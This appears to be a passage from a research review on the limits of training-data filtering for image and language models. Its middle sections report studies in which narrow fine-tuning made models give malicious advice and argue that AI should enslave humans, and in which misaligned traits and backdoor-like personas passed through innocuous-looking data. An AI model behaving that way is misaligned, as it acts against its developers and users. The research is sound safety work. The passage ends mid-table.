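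The model learned to draw all the held-out classes, in order of distance from the training classes. It began to draw the nearer ones correctly around the 20th pass through the data, and the small blue triangle around the 40th. Colour caused the delay, probably because most of the training images were red.

The ability to draw the small blue triangle appeared suddenly, and Okawa and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose a combination requires $n$ separate abilities, and the network has a probability $p$ of acquiring each one in any training step. The probability that it has them all after $t$ steps is

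$$P=\left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With $p=0.1$, a single ability has a 41 per cent chance of being present after 5 steps and an 88 per cent chance after 20. The chance that all three abilities in a combination are present is 7 per cent after 5 steps and 68 per cent after 20. A developer who tests an unfinished model for a harmful combination may therefore find nothing, even though the model has learned most of what the combination requires.

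The model failed to combine attributes correctly when the group chose different training classes. In one run, the only small objects in the training images were blue triangles, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training on the missing classes did not reliably fix this.

### How many combinations a model has to see

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, made the test harder by using two objects and more values. In one version, each picture shows a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours, which gives 100 colour pairs. They withheld pairs in sets of ten, with each colour appearing once on the sphere and once on the cube in every set. Even with eight sets withheld, the training data still included every colour on each object.

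The model became less accurate on the unseen pairs as the group withheld more of them. This happened with training sets of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 images, though accuracy was higher with larger sets. Colours were the easiest to recombine, then colour with number of objects, then colour with relative position. With half of the pairs withheld, mistakes in colour and number were usually near misses, such as one sphere too many, but mistakes in position had no clear pattern. In a more realistic version with ten kinds of objects, the model often drew only one object when given an unseen pair.

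Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, tested the effects of the number of combinations and the number of images separately. They used four shapes and eight colours, and varied how many of the 32 combinations appeared in a training set of fixed size. Covering more combinations raised accuracy on the unseen ones, even though the model saw fewer images of each. Adding images of the same combinations did not consistently raise accuracy. In a related test, accuracy on unseen combinations was near 40 per cent when each shape appeared in two colours on average, and 100 per cent when it appeared in six or more.

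The effect of coverage varied between pairs of attributes. The table shows the percentage of pictures of unseen combinations in which the less accurate attribute was correct:

| Pair of attributes | Attribute measured | 25% of combinations seen | 50% seen | 75% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9 | 54.6 | 100.0 |
| Position and size | Size | 46.3 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| Colour and count | Count | 38.2 | 37.7 | 97.4 |
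| Size and shape | Size | 26.2 | 50.5 | 72.3 |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The figures for shape and count are low partly because the model often drew objects that touched, and the scoring program treated them as one.

Jeong and colleagues call the failure to compose a fundamental limitation of current diffusion models, whereas the models of Sethi and colleagues composed most pairs almost perfectly at high coverage. The results are compatible because both groups found that composition fails when too many combinations are missing. By contrast, a developer who removes a few harmful combinations from a large dataset leaves nearly everything else in it.

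These models were all small and used synthetic pictures. Large text-to-image models still make many mistakes when drawing several objects, and the best of the eight that Sethi and colleagues tested drew the requested number of objects only 58 per cent of the time. But this unreliability offers little protection against harm. If a model produces a forbidden combination in one out of five attempts, a person who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 99 per cent chance of getting it at least once.

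### Why checking examples one at a time is not enough

Suppose images vary in three attributes with ten values each, so there are 1,000 possible combinations. If the training examples are one combination and variations that each change one of its attributes, as in the training classes of Okawa and colleagues, 28 examples are enough to show every value. Ten would be enough if each example used a new value for every attribute. A reviewer could correctly approve all 28 images without learning whether any of the other 972 combinations are acceptable. The proof by Hanneke and colleagues relies on a similar situation, in which every feature is acceptable by itself and the real examples give no information about which combinations are acceptable.

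Suppose a developer wants to filter one pair of values out of the larger dataset, which contains all 1,000 combinations. The pair occurs in ten of them. A perfect filter would remove those ten and keep 990, so each of the two values would still appear in 90 combinations. The model would train on 99 per cent of all combinations, and 75 per cent was enough for nearly perfect composition in six of the eight pairs that Sethi and colleagues tested. If large models behave the same way, a filter that removes only the forbidden combination leaves data well suited to teaching the model to produce it.

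Removing one of the two values altogether should work better, because models handle unfamiliar values much worse than unfamiliar combinations. When Sethi and colleagues trained a model on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, it could draw circles with radii up to about 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. Okawa and colleagues suggest that the removal need not be complete, since a model may not learn a feature from too few examples. But the threshold can be very low, as their model learned to change colour after about ten images of a large blue circle.

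The model also loses every acceptable use of the removed value. Developers still have a reason to keep individually lawful categories of images apart in training when a model could combine them into a depiction of abuse.

### Facts that no document states

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model could recover a fact after every statement of it was removed from the training text. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training the finished model further on a smaller dataset that gave only distances and compass directions between the coded cities and known ones. One distance places a city somewhere on a circle, a second usually narrows this to two points, and a third can decide between them.

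The new training data contained 25,225 examples, about 5,000 for each coded city. The researchers gave distances only to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that a close neighbour could not reveal the answer, and added noise so that the distances would not match memorized figures. When asked which city a code stood for, the models named the right one 56 per cent of the time. When asked to choose a typical food of the place from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, they assigned 57 per cent probability to the correct one, though the new data did not mention food.

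In another test, models were fine-tuned on individual tosses of biased coins. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell, with 90 per cent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Yet the right coin could be identified from the answer probabilities of 22 of the 24 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models. When GPT-3.5 instead received up to 200 examples in the prompt, it essentially failed at both the coin and city tasks. This suggests that the fine-tuned models learned the hidden facts during training and did not work them out from remembered examples when they answered.

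The ability was unreliable. For example, models struggled with more complicated mathematical functions. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make the much harder inferences that would matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were given, so this judgement may not hold for later models.

The statement that City 50337 is Paris was absent from the fine-tuning data. It was almost certainly absent from the pretraining text too, because the number was chosen at random. The pretraining text did contain the geography that the model needed to interpret the distances. A filter for statements of the hidden fact would have had nothing to remove. Removing the evidence would have required deleting distances, each of which is harmless and might be useful for something else.

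Models can infer more than facts from scattered evidence. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) notes that a fine-tuned model can describe the behaviour shown in its training examples. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds. In other conversations, the model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, and cited the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. The group also fine-tuned a model on 90 personal details that were individually harmless but together matched the biography of a notorious dictator, and the model adopted his persona.

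### Broad misbehaviour from a narrow task

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) reported a less expected generalization. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans. Such a model is misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions or its users' interests. *Nature* later published the work as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026).

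According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the study, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of unrelated questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The effect also appears with other models and tasks. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on risky financial data raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

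The training examples in these experiments were not harmless, since a programmer could identify the flaws in the code. When Betley and colleagues added an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on computer security, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The flaws alone therefore do not explain the misbehaviour, which also depended on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

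A simplified calculation shows how a stated reason could make this difference. Suppose a model uses its training examples as evidence of whether its character is helpful or malicious, and starts with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of helpful. If a malicious character would write insecure code 80 per cent of the time and a helpful one 1 per cent, each example of insecure code multiplies the odds of malice by 80. After two examples, the probability that the character is malicious is about 86 per cent. If the user has asked for insecure code for a lesson, both characters would write it, so the examples leave the odds unchanged. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights gradually and does not perform this calculation, but it could favour one kind of character for a similar reason.

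*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) finds that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that the worst ones for one model are not necessarily the worst for another. A filter that gives each example a fixed rating cannot account for this difference between models. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) filtered a collection of ordinary conversations by predicting which examples would cause misalignment. In a multiple-choice test of four models, this filter left the least added misalignment on three and tied for the least with an ordinary classifier on the fourth. Data filtering can therefore reduce misalignment even when the collection as a whole looks benign.

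### Was the behaviour already in the model?

The insecure-code fine-tuning data contained no arguments for enslaving humanity, but GPT-4o had already been pretrained on a huge amount of text. Such text includes villains in novels, stories about hostile machines and accounts of real cruelty. The pretraining data therefore probably contained examples of the broad misbehaviour, even though the fine-tuning data did not.

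Measurements of models before fine-tuning support this explanation and suggest that fine-tuning strengthens existing tendencies more than it creates new ones. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour was broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict how well a fine-tuned model would behave on a question from the internal activity the question produced before the narrow fine-tuning. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity associated with misalignment already present in the chat model, and Nadaf, who traced the effect to a set of persona features that also existed before fine-tuning.

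Removing the relevant pretraining text would be a more direct test. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining, including one with filtered data and one with extra examples of good behaviour. All four became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets, and no kind of pretraining consistently did better than the others. This is at most weak evidence that the behaviour does not need examples in the pretraining text, because the paper is about the influence of writing about AI, and a filter for that subject would leave many examples of human malice in the data.

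*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an artificial world in which tasks have two variants, which gave the researchers full control over the pretraining data. They varied the proportion of the second variant in pretraining, then used alignment training to teach the model to use the first. Next, they trained the model to return to the second variant on one task and measured how far the change spread to others. The pretraining mix made little difference for an easy task. For a hard task, the ratio of the change on other tasks to the change on the retrained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the share of the second variant in pretraining increased. The lowest share tested was 32.5 per cent, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the unwanted behaviour were absent from pretraining.

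### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

Developers often train one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. *Subliminal learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from text that has no apparent connection with them. In one experiment, a teacher that preferred owls continued sequences of numbers, and a student trained on these sequences came to prefer owls as well. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds 'Subliminal Learning' Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, students mentioned owls over 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent without this training.

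The later version in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, tests a harmful trait. The teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The student still became misaligned, even though the researchers applied their usual filter and also removed every response that contained any of 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666.

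A short calculation shows why it matters that teacher and student start from the same model. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change $\Delta$, which gave the teacher its trait. For some prompt, let $g$ be the gradient of the student's output, which describes how the output responds to each weight. The two outputs then differ by about $g\cdot\Delta$. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta\,(g\cdot\Delta)\,g$, and the part of this change that points along $\Delta$ is proportional to

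$$\eta\,(g\cdot\Delta)^2\ge 0$$

The step can therefore move the student towards the teacher's weights but not away from them, whatever the prompt is about. If the student had started as a different model from the teacher, $\Delta$ would no longer describe the difference between the two, and learning to imitate the teacher's numbers would not necessarily give the student the trait. The calculation covers only one small step, and it does not apply directly to a teacher that gets its trait from instructions in a prompt.

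*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) examined that case. Instructing the teacher to show a trait shifts its internal activity in a particular direction. When researchers removed this shift while the teacher wrote the training data, the student acquired almost none of the trait. When they added the shift without any instructions, students acquired the trait significantly more often than without it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains that the shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and that the student learns from these changes because it shares the teacher's arbitrary associations between numbers and traits. Most of the effect comes from a small fraction of the tokens.

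Cloud and colleagues originally reported that the effect occurred only when teacher and student shared a base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites more recent work by Draganov and colleagues, who found that traits can pass between different models when the teacher's prompts cover a broad range of subjects. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check this explanation for GPT-4.1. Nature Asia notes that most of the traits in the original study were simple, such as a favourite animal or tree.

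A filter found no examples of the trait to remove from the number lists, but the lists still carried information about it. Suppose a trait raises the frequency of a certain digit at a certain position from 10 to 11 per cent. A single list would look normal whichever digit it contained. In 10,000 lists, the digit would appear about 1,100 times instead of 1,000, a difference of more than three standard deviations. Someone could detect this by comparing the whole collection with lists from the same model without the trait, but not by judging the lists one at a time.

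## What removing bad examples from the data achieves

Removing harmful examples from the training set is the most obvious response to a model that produces harmful outputs. The argument that this cannot be a complete remedy has three premises:

1. Data filtering prevents an undesirable output only if matching examples in the training set caused it.
2. Some undesirable outputs have other causes.
3. Those outputs are frequent or grave enough to matter.

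If bad outputs can also have causes other than bad examples in the data, filtering alone is incomplete, though it may still prevent many of them. Such causes are well established for checkerboards and invented birthdays. Untrained networks produce checkerboards, and the lower bound on the rate of false statements assumes training text without errors. Other causes are harder to establish for violent and sexual pictures, because large image collections usually contain some, and developers can rarely be sure that they have removed them all.

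### Outputs that survive the removal of their examples

Filtering is most effective at preventing a model from copying its training data. In 2022, OpenAI described how it had prepared the training images for DALL·E 2, a text-to-image model. When it tested an earlier model with 50,000 prompts from the training set, the model reproduced the matching training image in a few hundred cases. All of these images had many near-duplicates in the training set, such as the same drawing of a clock showing different times. OpenAI removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset, then trained a new model and found no copied images in the same test.

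Removing the matching examples does not always work so well. Kong and Chaudhuri distinguish data deletion from redaction. Data deletion changes a trained model to resemble one trained without certain examples, while redaction changes it to stop producing a given set of undesirable outputs. They show the difference with a toy case in which the data follow a standard normal distribution and the undesirable values are the 13.4 per cent that lie at least 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. The model is a bell curve, and training fits its mean and standard deviation to the data.

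Kong and Chaudhuri illustrate the case with 80 samples, but one can also calculate the result for unlimited data. After perfect filtering, the variance of the remaining data is

$$\sigma^2=1-\frac{2\times1.5\times\varphi(1.5)}{0.866}\approx0.55$$

where $\varphi(1.5)\approx0.130$ is the height of the standard bell curve at 1.5, and 0.866 is the share of the data that remains. The refitted model has a standard deviation of about 0.74, so the limit of 1.5 is now about two standard deviations from the mean, and 4.3 per cent of the model's outputs still lie beyond it. Successful redaction would instead keep the original curve between −1.5 and 1.5, scale it up by about 15 per cent, and leave nothing outside.

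The undesirable outputs remain because a bell curve cannot end abruptly. A more flexible model could represent the cut-off, though neural networks also have trouble with sharp boundaries, as the overly smooth scores between modes show. A developer who had to use a bell curve could reduce the undesirable outputs to about 0.5 per cent by removing all data more than one standard deviation from the mean, but this would also discard a fifth of the acceptable data. Acceptable values between 1 and 1.5 standard deviations from the mean would then make up only 6 per cent of the outputs, compared with 21 per cent under successful redaction.

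If the training set contains none of the undesirable examples, deletion has nothing to remove and returns the same model, but redaction still has a definite goal.

Filtering can also prevent more than the argument implies, because removing every example of one element can prevent combinations that include it, even if those combinations never appeared in the data. A more accurate premise is that filtering prevents an output only to the extent that the output depends on the removed data. The argument still works with this premise, but it doesn't rule out that a sufficiently broad filter would be enough.

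### One image model, seven training sets

Existing image models differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show what filtering achieves. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) therefore trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter text-to-image model on seven different training sets. They started with 7.94 million captioned images made by other generators. The LlavaGuard classifier flagged 96,000 of them (1.2 per cent) as unsafe, using nine categories that include violence, nudity, sexual content, weapons or drugs, and self-harm.

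One training set left out every flagged image. Two others contained repeated copies of the flagged images, which raised their share to 5 and 9.6 per cent. After training, each model generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts intended to elicit unsafe content. LlavaGuard then classified the results:

| Training images (millions) | Unsafe share of training images (%) | Number of unsafe training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts (%) | Safe prompts only (%) | Adversarial prompts only (%) |
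|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 | 0 | 0 | 16.6 | 1.2 | 18.3 |
| 7.94 | 1.2 | 96,000 | 20.6 | 0.9 | 22.8 |
| 8.24 | 5.0 | 412,000 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 28.2 |
| 8.64 | 9.6 | 829,000 | 26.4 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| 1.00 | 1.2 | 12,100 | 21.5 | 0.6 | 23.8 |
| 0.10 | 1.2 | 1,200 | 23.5 | 1.4 | 26.0 |
| 1.00 | 9.6 | 96,000 | 26.2 | 1.5 | 29.0 |

Unsafe training images increased unsafe outputs, but most unsafe outputs did not depend on them. Removing all the flagged images from the original collection lowered the rate of unsafe outputs from 20.6 to 16.6 per cent, so filtering prevented about a fifth of them. The benefit appeared only with adversarial prompts, since every model's rate was about 1 per cent with safe prompts.

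The difference between the filtered and original collections is unlikely to be due to chance. The group trained five models on each, using different random seeds, and the average rate was 17.7 per cent for the filtered collection and 21.8 per cent for the original. The filtered models' rates ranged from 14.5 to 19.3 per cent, all below the lowest rate for the original collection, 21.6 per cent. In both published grids of results, the first row and the first column contain the same five numbers, which suggests a copying error, so the exact averages may need correction. A separate retraining with two seeds showed a similar difference.

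Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the share of unsafe images in the training data matters more than their number. Two training sets contained the same 96,000 unsafe images, but 20.6 per cent of the model's outputs were unsafe when the whole set had 7.94 million images and 26.2 per cent when it had one million. With the share fixed at 1.2 per cent, the rates of unsafe outputs for the two sizes did not differ significantly. A developer with a larger dataset would therefore have to remove more unsafe images to get the same benefit.

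Every model was trained on about 25.6 million images, counting repeats, so a higher share of unsafe images in the training set also meant more of them in total. To separate the effect of the share from that of the total, the group trained another model for twice as many steps on a set with 0.6 per cent unsafe images. Its rate of unsafe outputs stayed near 18.4 per cent during the second half of training, even though the number of unsafe images it had been trained on doubled.

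By the end of training, this model had seen about as many unsafe images as the 1.2 per cent model had after the normal number of steps. On a sample of 4,000 prompts, their rates were 18.8 and 20.0 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that the share matters is therefore stronger for large differences than for small ones.

Including the flagged images increased some categories of output more than others. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5 per cent of the flagged images in the original collection, but outputs in that category rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Nudity made up 27.9 per cent, and outputs showing it rose by 1.8 points. Friedrich and colleagues therefore recommend choosing which categories to filter according to their effect on outputs rather than how common they are.

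Filtering out 1.2 per cent of the training images did not measurably reduce the quality of the generated images. FID, where lower is better, was 28.1 for the filtered set and 27.9 for the original. Scores for how well images matched their prompts and how much people would probably like them did not consistently fall either. These measures can miss serious problems, though, as the tests with hands showed. Filtering also helped a model three times as large, whose rate was 16.3 per cent with the filtered set and 19.7 per cent with the original.

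### Why a filtered training set still led to unsafe pictures

LlavaGuard flagged 16.6 per cent of the outputs from a model trained only on images it had not flagged. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the model combined safe elements into unsafe images. They reached this explanation by ruling out others, so its strength depends on how thoroughly they ruled them out.

LlavaGuard could have missed some unsafe training images. Three other classifiers checked the images it had passed, and at least two of the three flagged 1.0 per cent of them. Friedrich and colleagues consider this far too little to explain the remaining unsafe outputs. Their own experiment weakens that reasoning, because a training set with 1.2 per cent unsafe images added four percentage points to the rate of unsafe outputs.

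Retraining with a stricter filter provides better evidence. The group removed every image that any of the four classifiers flagged, another 14.7 per cent of the collection, and the rate fell only to 13.6 per cent. With smaller training sets of equal size, the stricter filter lowered the rate from 15.3 to 13.8 per cent. Both reductions are within the variation between seeds, so the stricter filter may have had little effect. Unsafe images that all four classifiers missed could still account for some of the remainder.

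The problem is unlikely to be specific to synthetic training images, which were suspect because they came from generators with unknown training data. When the group trained a model on 1.49 million real photographs that LlavaGuard had passed, the rate rose to 23.1 per cent. This result is weaker evidence against missed images as the cause, because the other classifiers flagged about another 5 per cent of the photographs, and the group did not train a model without those.

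LlavaGuard may also have misclassified some outputs. For the filtered model, the four classifiers gave rates from 9.2 to 19.3 per cent, though all four showed that more contamination led to more unsafe outputs. LlavaGuard flagged only about 1 per cent of pictures from safe prompts, so it seldom misclassifies ordinary pictures as unsafe, but it may do so more often with distorted ones. A quarter of the way through training, the filtered model's rate was about 30 per cent, almost twice its final rate. The unfinished model had probably learned no more about unsafe subjects than the finished one, so LlavaGuard may have flagged some of its pictures because they were poorly drawn. Human ratings of a few hundred images would show how many of the final outputs were unsafe.

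The model also drew on information from outside the filtered images. Its text encoder, a separate network that turns the prompt into numbers, had already learned from other data, which the group did not filter. Image networks that had learned from other pictures also provided feedback during training. With the filtered images, the unsafe rate depended on the text encoder. It was 16.6 per cent with the usual encoder, 14.7 per cent with one called CLIP, and 9.6 per cent with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to suppress unsafe meanings. Filtering and SafeCLIP together reduced the original rate of 20.6 per cent by more than half.

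Friedrich and colleagues tested whether the usual encoder conveyed unsafe content through one simple signal. They calculated the average difference between the encoder's outputs for 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts, then removed that difference while the model generated images. The rate of unsafe images went from 15.6 to 16.8 per cent. This rules out one form of influence, but an encoder could represent unsafe content in many other ways.

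Composition is still a plausible explanation for many of the unsafe outputs that remain, and it fits the differences between categories. Violent pictures made up 7.1 per cent of outputs at the highest level of contamination and 5.0 per cent with no flagged training images, so 70 per cent remained. For nudity, the figures were 5.1 and 2.7 per cent, so about half remained. A violent scene is often an unusual arrangement of ordinary things, like the stabbing composed from a cook and a sleeping man. There are fewer ways to compose a nude figure from pictures of clothed people. A direct test would remove one of the safe elements from the training set and check whether the unsafe combination disappeared, but the group did not run one.

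### Safe fine-tuning made the models less safe

Developers usually train an image model further before releasing it, often to make its pictures more attractive. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models on about 3,100 attractive images that none of the four classifiers had flagged. Every model then produced more unsafe outputs. The rate for the filtered model rose by 8.7 points to 25.3 per cent, and the rate for the most contaminated one rose by 5.8 points to 32.2 per cent. The filtered model still had the lower rate of the two, but the gap shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 points.

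This fine-tuning went through the same few images about 1,600 times. When the group later repeated it with SafeCLIP, the outputs became so distorted that they triggered the classifier. Distortion might also explain the original increase. But in a much shorter run, the rate with the usual encoder again rose by 8.7 points, and with SafeCLIP it rose by 9.4 points to 18.6 per cent.

The added images all appeared safe, so the increase supports the premise that unsafe outputs can have causes other than matching examples. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the pictures more realistic, so the model more convincingly depicted what an adversarial prompt requested. A developer who measures safety after pretraining but not after fine-tuning would miss this change.

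### How much the remaining outputs matter

Nine-tenths of the prompts were adversarial, so the rate of 16.6 per cent does not describe ordinary use. Suppose a service generates a million images and one request in 1,000 is adversarial. At the measured rates, those 1,000 requests would produce about 183 unsafe images with the filtered model and 228 with the unfiltered one. Whether 183 is acceptable depends on what the images show and how people use them.

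Users can also repeat a request until the model produces an unsafe image. Friedrich and colleagues had the filtered model generate 16 images for each of 256 prompts. About 16 per cent of the images were unsafe, but about 43 per cent of the prompts led to at least one unsafe image. Only 2 per cent of the prompts led to unsafe images every time, so blocking just those prompts would solve little of the problem.

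Among 17 models with public weights, released between October 2022 and early 2026, the unsafe rate on these prompts rose by about six percentage points a year. The group cautions that this could reflect better image quality as well as weaker precautions. Developers also define unsafe content differently, so a model that follows its developer's policy may fail a broader test.

The experiment does not measure the most serious outputs, such as depictions of child abuse, because the group could not legally train or test models on illegal material. Even a very low rate of such content could be unacceptable, so the argument does not depend on a figure like 16.6 per cent. If half of the flagged outputs were mistakes by the classifier, the unsafe rate would still be about 8 per cent. The evidence therefore supports the claim that, for text-to-image models, removing flagged images is not enough by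 itself.

### Harm that requires specific knowledge

Filtering the training data is more useful when harm depends on specific knowledge, such as dangerous technical information. A model can rearrange familiar objects into a violent scene, but it cannot work out an arbitrary fact that is missing from its training text. This limitation also leads language models to invent birthdays.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They wanted to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and measured it with questions about related but fairly harmless biology. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which amounted to 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. For the last stage, a weaker filter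 used a classifier to review the flagged documents and removed about half as many. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

Multiple-choice questions can overstate what a model knows. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original set, so the group removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another test, each model rated the possible answers separately, so it could not compare them. Models trained on the filtered data scored no better than chance on that test, and the group found no decline in their performance on unrelated subjects.

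Filtering also made the models harder to tamper with. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, and safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps of such training. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text.

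O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could use the answer when given a passage containing it, so filtering would not prevent a model from using dangerous information that it found through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and a passage with the answer.

The group also points out that 300 million tokens is not much training. An attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run many more, though good training data may be hard to get. The harmless substitute dataset and its questions cost more than \$200,000 to make. The models were also weaker than other public models of similar size, and factual questions do not test whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

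Removing whole documents discards harmless text along with the dangerous parts. Rathi and Radford tried removing individual tokens instead (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026). They used medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. In one version, the model could still read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, they replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder.

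After token filtering with the placeholder, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to cutting the computing power by a factor of about 30. Both methods became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, the largest model also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, without a noticeable loss in other subjects.

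These models are much smaller than current commercial ones, so the trend may not continue. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering. As an example of how little text can be enough for a model to learn from, Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early language model that learned some French from short quotations in otherwise English documents. They also found that a poor classifier could still be effective if it removed more text to avoid missing relevant passages, given enough computing power for training.

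### Why filtering works for some harms and not others

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that filtering training data can create durable safeguards when it covers an entire field of science or engineering. Filtering has not done so for toxicity, refusing harmful requests, or narrower scientific topics. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small part of the training text, and that general tendencies such as toxicity do not require such knowledge.

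A filter's effect also depends on its breadth. The keyword filter in *Deep Ignorance* probably removed many harmless documents, including background that a model could have used to work out missing facts. A filter that removes only explicit instructions would leave that background in place. A narrow topic is also harder to isolate, because the surrounding field may contain much of the same information. This fits the revised premise that filtering works only to the extent that an output depends on the removed data.

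A model could still infer what a broad filter removed, much as the models described earlier identified Paris from distances alone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can arise in practice from data that passed a filter. Technical knowledge may be harder to infer than a city's location, because it often consists of many details that no other text implies.

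Most leading developers use some basic filtering, according to Rathi and Radford, but outsiders cannot easily judge how well it works. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering for harmful content said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexually explicit content and certain personal data. Beam's developers planned to add filters for individual harms in future models. They also trained a separate model for safety and transferred what it had learned to the final model, so they did not rely on filtering alone.

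### Side effects of filtering

Filtering out bad examples can change the balance of the remaining data. OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image model, one on the full dataset and one on the same dataset with violent and sexual images removed. The filtered version generally produced less explicit content. But when the prompt was "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, while the filtered version produced almost only men.

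OpenAI found a likely cause in the captions, where filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14 per cent and that of "man" by only 6 per cent. It suggested that the original images may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often, and that the classifiers may have been biased. The change in the captions seems small compared with the change in the pictures, so the keyword count, which OpenAI calls a proxy, may have captured only part of the shift.

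Its remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. For the real dataset, OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate the probability that an image came from the unfiltered collection, and used the weight

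$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

An image with an 80 per cent probability of coming from the unfiltered collection would count four times. After this reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1 per cent of their original values. Reweighting can restore the balance only if enough suitable images remain, and it cannot bring back a kind of image that the filter removed completely.

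Filters also discard acceptable data. OpenAI set its classifiers to avoid missing bad images, and they removed about 5 per cent of the dataset. Most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's policy. The company preferred these errors because adding data later would be easier than removing what a model had learned.

The loss may matter more as developers run short of text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared training on unfiltered web text with training on five versions filtered for quality. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted text best when trained on the unfiltered version. Even documents with their words in random order helped large enough models. But these filters removed between 50 and 98 per cent of the text, far more than the filters in *Deep Ignorance* did.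 The experiments also measured how well models predicted text, not how safe they were.

Removing toxic text can also make a model harder to correct later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained language models with one billion parameters on the same clean web text, to which they added different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. They then tried several methods of reducing toxicity. Steering, for example, shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text. The table compares models with no 4chan text and with 10 per cent, using prompts about 13 demographic groups. Lower is better for both scores, and the second measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text:

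| Correction | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Prediction loss, clean data | Prediction loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
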